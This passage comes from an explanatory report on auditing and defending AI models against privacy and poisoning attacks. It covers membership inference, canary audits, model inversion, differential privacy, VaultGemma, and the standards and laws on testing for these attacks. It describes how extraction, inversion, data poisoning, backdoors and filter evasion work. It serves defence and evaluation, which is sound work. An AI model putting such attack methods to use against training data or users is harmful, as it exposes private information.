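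For many documents, the chance of correctly identifying whether they were in the training data was close to one half, and retraining on the same data in a different order could change the result. This kind of audit is therefore better evidence about a training procedure than about one person's record.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the documents most exposed to membership inference were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored highest, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. A 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one would have required about 230,000 attempts. A developer who tests only for recited text could therefore miss a membership leak.

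Some weaker attacks on language models have reported AUCs of about 0.8, but these were measured using newer documents as non-members, the comparison that Zhang, Das and colleagues criticised. Hayes and colleagues note that such attacks often barely beat guessing in fairer tests. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain why fair non-members are hard to find. A model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and fan discussions, so the book is not clearly a non-member even if it was left out of the training data. Developers also sometimes train on material from after the official cut-off date.

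Developers can avoid much of this by setting aside a random sample of documents before training, but an outside auditor who arrives after training can't.

### Canaries and single-run audits

A canary is an artificial record that a developer plants in the training data. For example, Zhang, Das and colleagues suggested adding random nine-digit numbers to news articles. Canaries make it easy to get a fair set of non-members, the comparison records that were not used in training, because the developer can generate as many unused canaries as the test needs. The developer can also make canaries unusual, which brings them closer to a worst case than a typical web page. Their drawback, as Carlini and colleagues point out, is that the developer has to change the training pipeline in advance. Most auditors attack the model after it has been trained.

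A tester using a single canary would have to train many models to collect enough results. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 how to do the audit with one training run. Suppose a developer prepares 1,000 canaries and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training, a tester who hasn't seen the coin flips guesses which canaries were included, for example by picking those with the lowest loss. If the model leaks nothing, the tester should get about 500 right. A score of 600 would be far too high to explain by luck.

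A score near 500 is less informative, because a stronger attack might do better and the canaries may not resemble the real records most at risk. Developers can't reliably fix a leak by deleting the records an audit flags. Wen and colleagues cite research on a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records leaves others exposed in their place.

### A risk score for model inversion

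Membership inference starts from a record that the tester already has, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could reconstruct from the model alone. Shumaker and colleagues built their automated pipeline to estimate this for military image classifiers, which an enemy might capture. They had found no earlier toolkit with risk measures for inversion. The pipeline reconstructs images for each category and calculates four percentages:

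- **Quality loss** is how often a second classifier assigns the reconstructions to the right category.
- **Feature loss** is how often an AI model's written descriptions of the reconstructions lead to the right category name.
- **Label loss** is how often an AI model matches the reconstructions themselves to the right name.
- **Model stealing loss** is how accurately a classifier further trained on the reconstructions can sort the original training data.

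The risk score is the average of the four. A score below 55% counts as low risk and one above 65% as high. On photographs of ten everyday categories, the VGG16 network design scored high, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low. The rating also depended on the attack, with VGG16 dropping to medium, at 60.7%, when the researchers switched to the GAN-based attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019.

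The scores for a VGG16 model trained on military vehicles are harder to interpret. Its quality loss was 100%, but its overall score was only 40.9%, which counts as low risk, partly because the AI models used for the other measures were bad at recognising military vehicles. When the researchers trained those models and the attack's image generator on vehicle pictures, the score rose to 46.0%. A low score can therefore result from weak testing tools. The 100% quality loss is no more reliable, because a second classifier can accept images that don't look like the target, as Ho and colleagues showed for faces.

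The pipeline is most useful for estimating whether someone could work out what a captured model recognises, which an army may well want to hide. It is much less useful for determining whether a particular training photograph has leaked, and it doesn't cover language models.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, compares two training runs that differ in a single record. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private if the following holds for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results:

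P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is an allowance for cases that break this limit, so it should be tiny.

To apply this to membership inference, let S be all the results that would lead a tester to say "this record was in the training data". If D contains the record and D′ doesn't, the formula becomes:

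true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If ε = 2 and δ is negligible, a tester who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of members, because the limit is the false positive rate times e^ε (about 7.4). This holds even if the tester has the model's parameters and knows every other training record.

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a 1% false-positive rate the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which has no effect because it is above 100%. Swapping D and D′ gives a second bound, but that still allows the tester to find 99.97% of members. The guarantee becomes useful only at much lower false-positive rates, such as one in 100,000, where the tester could find at most about 3% of members.

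The formula gives the worst case, and real attacks on a model with ε = 8 may be far less successful than it allows. The developer would then be relying on known attacks being weak, and only an audit can measure how weak they are.

### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes how the program uses gradients, the calculated changes that would make the model fit its examples better. Each training step goes as follows:

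1. The program picks a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each.
2. It shrinks any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This is called clipping.
3. It adds the gradients together, along with random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the parameters.

Suppose the limit on gradient length is 1 and an unusual medical record has a gradient of length 50. Clipping shortens that gradient to 1, and the added noise makes it hard to tell whether the record was included. Each training step still leaks a little information, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over all of training.

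The noise stays the same size as the batch grows, while the patterns that examples share add up, so the noise has less effect in large batches. Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise using a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training would use, in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of a model trained this way.

The guarantee also depends on the program doing exactly what the mathematics assumes. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for this kind of training, warns that it is difficult to combine with existing training libraries correctly, and difficult to check afterwards. A canary audit can catch some mistakes. At ε = 2 with a negligible δ, a tester can guess each canary's coin flip correctly with a probability of at most:

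e^2 ÷ (1 + e^2) = 88%

If the tester got 950 out of 1,000 right, the developer could be practically certain that the claimed guarantee was wrong.

### VaultGemma and its cost

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences.

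Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It found no exact or close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model and Gemma 3 had some. The cost was a large loss of ability, as these benchmark scores show:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
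| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy did roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 may overstate how much differential privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the older design and training data of Gemma 2.

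In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether VaultGemma also makes more factual errors. They had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before the Wikipedia articles existed. The version of Gemma 2 they tested scored 50.3%. It was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but had about twice as many parameters.

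Ramesh and colleagues found that a differentially private model often gets rare facts wrong rather than leaving them out. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model with differential privacy and found that the noise added during training spread its predictions over more possible next tokens, making wrong answers more likely.

One experiment trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2, probably because its very large batches made the noise relatively small. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore better evidence of a problem with small private datasets than of a general threshold.

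Google has not announced a larger successor to VaultGemma in Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* posts from December 2025 to 2 October 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. Recent work has mostly applied differential privacy to fine-tuning. Google has used it internally to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy*, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a code-completion model. Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in pretraining can still leak.

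### Repeated facts and general patterns

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If a person's illness appears in a single forum post, the model should answer questions about it almost as if it had not been trained on the post. If hundreds of pages mention the illness, the model can learn about it from them collectively, even if each page contributes little.

Exact copies weaken the guarantee too. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate sequence. Removing two copies means applying the formula twice, so the factor at ε = 2 becomes:

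e^2 × e^2 = e^4 ≈ 55

At a 1% false positive rate, a tester could identify up to 7.4% of the training documents that appear once and up to 55% of those that appear twice. With three copies, the maximum ratio of true to false positive rates is about 403, so the ε = 2 guarantee no longer limits how many the tester could find. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out leakage of repeated documents, though Google's memorisation test found no sign of it.

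Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers can tell whose data is whose. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does this with emails from the energy company Enron, using a model with 355 million parameters already trained on public text. Ownership is rarely as clear for web pages. Even with user-level protection, a model could learn about someone from emails that several of their colleagues wrote.

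Differential privacy also doesn't stop inferences from patterns that hold across a population, such as the link between warfarin dose and a gene. It only limits how much one patient's decision to take part can affect the results.

Face recognition is a harder case because a model can't recognise an employee whose photographs made almost no difference to it. Jin and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested defences against model inversion. DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate from 73% to about 21%, but lowered the classifier's accuracy to 61.7%.

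Their own defence kept accuracy at 98.4% for the same attack success rate. It classifies many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label, so an attacker learns less from small changes to a picture. At its strongest, it cut the attack's success rate to 4%. However, their proof covers the privacy of submitted inputs, not the training data. The protection against inversion has only been shown experimentally, for one attack. The defence also needs more computing power for every query.

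### Cheaper protections

Most developers rely on measures that have no mathematical guarantee. Each one addresses a particular kind of leak.

**Deduplication** reduces word-for-word memorisation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that it made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. A model can still memorise a passage that appears only once, and deduplication doesn't protect a fact that different pages express in different words. It also makes a sequence-level guarantee such as VaultGemma's more meaningful, since fewer sequences have copies.

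Developers can also remove names, addresses and other identifying details before training. In *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*, Oualha warns that someone may still identify people by linking the remaining details to another dataset.

**Hiding confidence scores** makes it harder to invert a classifier or infer membership. Rounding the scores stopped the face-reconstruction attack of 2015, but newer attacks can work from labels alone. Hiding scores does not stop a chatbot from reciting a training document.

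**Output filters** block memorised text before it reaches the user. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but the model still produced the text in slightly altered form. Oualha adds that jailbreaks remain a threat to systems with filters.

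**Access limits** make attacks slower and more expensive. A cap on queries would seriously hinder an attack that needs 230,000 attempts at one passage, but it would do much less to protect a model that readily reproduces long passages. Keeping the parameters private prevents white-box attacks unless someone steals them. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it can't limit queries, filter outputs or hide scores for anyone who has downloaded them.

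A developer who discovers a leak after training may try **machine unlearning**, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model. One exact method, SISA, splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, much like the voting defence against poisoning. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the models that used it. Large language models are rarely built this way, so developers usually have to use approximate methods. Rando and colleagues point out that these are hard to check, because a model that no longer produces a piece of information may still have it in its parameters.

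## Which standards and laws cover these attacks?

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to protect their systems against data poisoning and "confidentiality attacks", which include model inversion, but this duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. European data protection law already applies to models that contain personal data. Most other documents covering these attacks are voluntary, and they usually let each company decide what counts as a pass.

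### What the AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. A chatbot that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, but a chatbot is not high-risk just because it generates text.

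Article 15(5) requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks, and inputs designed to make a model fail. It does not prescribe a particular test or a maximum attack success rate, and the words "where appropriate" let a provider argue that a measure doesn't suit its system.

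In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date, such as an older hiring tool, has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

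The amendments also give the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, stronger powers over the companies it supervises directly. Its officials can order access to an AI system, inspect a company's premises and copy its data and records. This would let them check training data for poisoning, which a tester with only a chat window cannot do.

### The European standard for Article 15(5)

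The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to help providers comply with Article 15(5). They sent the draft, *prEN 18282*, to their national members for comment in May 2026. According to DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market.

The draft covers both attacks that the ISO proposal leaves out of its red teaming. Its definition of confidentiality attacks includes model inversion, membership inference and model extraction. Its definition of data poisoning is broader than usual, including tampering with documents that a system retrieves while in use. A supplier could therefore report a "poisoning test" that checked only the company files a chatbot reads, so a buyer would need to ask whether anyone had examined the training data.

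For each type of attack, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve it, and to limit its effects. It also includes clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, testing confidentiality and documenting the results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

The drafters say they provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, and the draft has a clause on acceptance criteria. The free preview doesn't include the criteria, so readers can't tell whether they contain numerical thresholds without buying the full draft from a national standards body or reseller.

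Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed the standard as under development in September 2026, and the draft's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided that they could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). In that case, they would address the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

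According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the published standard gains legal effect only if the Commission reviews it against the Act, is satisfied, and has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Providers can still choose another way to comply.

One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and the standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Compliance with EN 18286 shows that a supplier manages quality in an approved way, but not that its model resists poisoning or inversion.

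### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If someone can extract personal data from a trained model, the developer may have legal duties for the model as well as the dataset. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a common approach to this.

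In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- someone obtaining such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

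Prompt-based red teaming mainly provides evidence about the second condition. The first condition also covers attacks that use a model's parameters, and these attacks matter most when the developer publishes the parameters. Anyone can then train the model further, which may make it output memorised passages that the chatbot no longer produces. Testing only the chatbot's replies would give the developer little evidence about that risk.

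The authorities decide case by case, starting with the developer's documentation. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, names model inversion among the relevant attacks and lists the model's design, analysis and testing as possible evidence. The opinion sets no numeric threshold for "insignificant", such as a maximum ε for differential privacy or a maximum success rate for membership inference. A guarantee like VaultGemma's would be strong evidence only about facts that the training data doesn't repeat.

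The opinion is not a law, but Jambert and De Cicco (2025) explain in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that national authorities must take "utmost account" of it in specific cases, and that the Board could then issue a binding decision. They also note that the Board could answer only the questions it was asked and had only eight weeks, or 14 for a complex case, which left little time for public consultation.

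The Board adopted broader draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), reports that the draft takes account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court on what counts as anonymous. The final guidelines may therefore change how authorities apply the 2024 opinion.

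### Voluntary standards

The ISO proposal that excludes these attacks is part 8 of a series, and two other parts cover testing more broadly. Part 2, published by ISO/IEC (2025), explains how to apply an existing set of software-testing standards to AI. Testers start from the risks of a particular system and choose methods to match. A tester who considers poisoning a serious risk would therefore have reason to ask for the training data.

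Part 7, on red teaming, is still in development. ISO/IEC describes it as guidance for all types of AI systems on how to identify attack vectors, plan an exercise and report the findings. Its scope isn't limited to prompts, but it doesn't name poisoning or inversion. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and a Serbian catalogue still listed it at that first stage in March 2026.

A different ISO and IEC committee, on information security, wrote the standard that covers both attacks most directly. ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, reports that the standard offers about a page of advice on each threat, including poisoning, membership inference and model inversion. The commentary criticises the standard for largely leaving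 out accidents and insiders. Insiders matter for poisoning because the people who write or rate training examples may work for the developer.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published an AI security standard, EN 304 223, in late 2025. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes it as a mix of mandatory "shall" provisions and recommended "should" provisions. The standard is voluntary, so the "shall" provisions bind only organisations that choose to follow it or agree to do so in a contract. Developers have to test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it are expected to test it again before deployment. Developers also have to treat major updates as new releases, which is useful because each round of training can introduce poisoned data or bring back suppressed text. Woolslayer expected EU countries to adopt the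 standard nationally by late 2026.

Woolslayer, whose employer HackerOne sells red teaming, argues that red teaming is designed to find leaked training data and changes in behaviour caused by poisoning. This claim is reasonable for a chatbot that recites personal data or has become obviously worse, but too optimistic for a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

### Practical guidance

The most detailed public test instructions come from OWASP, a non-profit software security community. To detect poisoning, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends checking the model's answers on a test set that represents its intended behaviour. This would catch poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall, but would probably miss a backdoor like the ones in the traffic-sign experiment.

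The guide is stronger on chatbots that search a company's files. Testers add altered documents through routes a real attacker could use, such as a wiki edit or a shared folder, and check whether the chatbot's answers change. They also try to reconstruct text from the stored embeddings, as someone with a stolen copy of the database could. OWASP warns that prompt-only red teaming will miss many faults in these systems.

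Free testing software covers these attacks unevenly. OWASP's review lists tests for model inversion and membership inference in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but not in Armory, Foolbox or DeepSec, three other tools for predictive AI. It lists no tests for training-data poisoning in any of the four, although the IBM toolbox and Armory can simulate model poisoning during development.

OWASP's instructions for prompt attacks define a failure as harm that the organisation can't accept, given how likely the attack is. Two companies could therefore get identical results and reach opposite verdicts. This makes sense for managing risk, since a leaked phone number matters more in a hospital's chatbot than in a game, but outsiders can learn little from a "pass" unless the company also publishes its criteria.

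*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into 12 types and describes what an attacker needs and what harm could follow. It lists model inversion alongside attribute inference, membership inference and data extraction. It also lists two less familiar effects of data poisoning, which can make a model leak other training data and can stop machine unlearning from working. A company that treats poisoning only as a threat to accuracy would overlook both. The institute intends the catalogue as a starting point for choosing countermeasures and does not require any.

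In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other US and foreign agencies published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. They recommend tracking where data came from, checking that it hasn't changed and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. These controls address poisoning more directly than prompt testing does, except when an attacker poisoned a page before the developer collected it.

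The table compares these documents as of December 2026.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Controls | No number |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | In use; authorities must take utmost account of it | Documentation, with tests as possible evidence | "Insignificant" likelihood, with no number |
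| prEN 18282 | Draft; voluntary | Controls, tests and documentation | Has acceptance criteria, but the free preview omits them |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; voluntary | Controls and security tests | None in Woolslayer's account |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published; guidance | Advice on detection and controls | None in its stated scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published; voluntary | A process for choosing tests | None in its stated scope |
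| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In development | A process for red teaming and reporting | None in its stated scope |
| OWASP testing guide | Published; guidance | Tests | Each organisation decides what risk to accept |
| Japan's attack catalogue | Published; information only | Nothing | None |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Published; guidance | Controls on data | None |

### Is the exclusion reasonable?

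The ISO proposal is meant to produce assessments that different testers can reproduce and compare. Prompts suit this aim because a tester can send the same ones to any chatbot. Checks for poisoning are much less uniform. In the TrojAI programme, a method that did very well one year was barely better than guessing on the next year's version of the same task. Requiring such a check would give an unreliable result the authority of an international standard.

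Lack of access is another practical reason for the exclusion. A company that buys a chatbot usually can't see the training data or the parameters, and neither can the testing firm it hires. Many of the people who most need an outside assessment couldn't use a standard that required access to both.

The work also calls for different skills. Someone who is good at drawing harmful answers out of a chatbot may know little about tracing a dataset's source or auditing differential privacy. A joint ISO and IEC security committee has already published guidance on these attacks, and part 7 of the testing series could cover red teaming more broadly. Leaving the attacks out of part 8 may therefore be a sensible division of labour.

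However, that division protects a buyer only if someone does the rest of the work. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice without requiring tests, part 7 was still at an early stage when last listed, and the European draft targets high-risk systems. A company that buys an ordinary customer-service chatbot could receive a part 8 assessment without ever seeing evidence about poisoning or inversion.

A buyer might not notice the gap, because someone who reads that a system passed red teaming under an international standard could reasonably assume that the testers had tried the main known attacks. Comparable scores could make the gap even harder to notice, since two chatbots could get the same score even if their training data is very different and only one of them was poisoned. The risk of poisoning is no smaller when testers can't check for it because they lack access.

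On balance, the exclusion is a reasonable limit on what testers have to do, provided that they report it prominently. It would be much harder to defend if testers could describe a system as "red-teamed" without naming the attacks they left out.

### What a test report should disclose

Singapore, which proposed the ISO standard, has begun accrediting firms that test AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the media regulator IMDA, runs the scheme and accredited its first five firms in October 2026. Applicants undergo technical, operational and financial evaluations of their competence, track record and ability to deliver, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*.

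Accreditation lasts a year and applies to the firm, not to the systems it tests. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that it recognises specific testing competencies and does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system (AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026)). A buyer who sees only the word "accredited" could miss this limit, just as a buyer could miss the exclusion in part 8. The scope statement in a test report can make both clear. For example:

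> The testers are accredited to test chatbots with prompts. In October 2026, they sent 10,000 prompts to version 3.1 through the customer interface. They did not see the training data or the model's parameters. They did not test for data poisoning or model inversion, and these results are not evidence about either.

The last sentence matters most, because a reader can't infer it from a list of the tests the firm ran. OWASP similarly advises testers of AI agents to name untested threats and treat gaps in coverage as findings, advice that would suit chatbots just as well.

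The report should also explain how the testers counted failures, and give figures both for single attempts and for any failure in 32 attempts. The experiments with poisoned agents showed that a model can look much safer when testers count only single attempts.

Testers should report any personal data the chatbot recites during the test, even though model inversion is outside their scope. If the developer has run its own checks for poisoning or leakage, the report should name each check, the model version and who ran it. A buyer could then ask for the results of a canary audit or the provenance records for the training data, instead of a general assurance that the model is safe.
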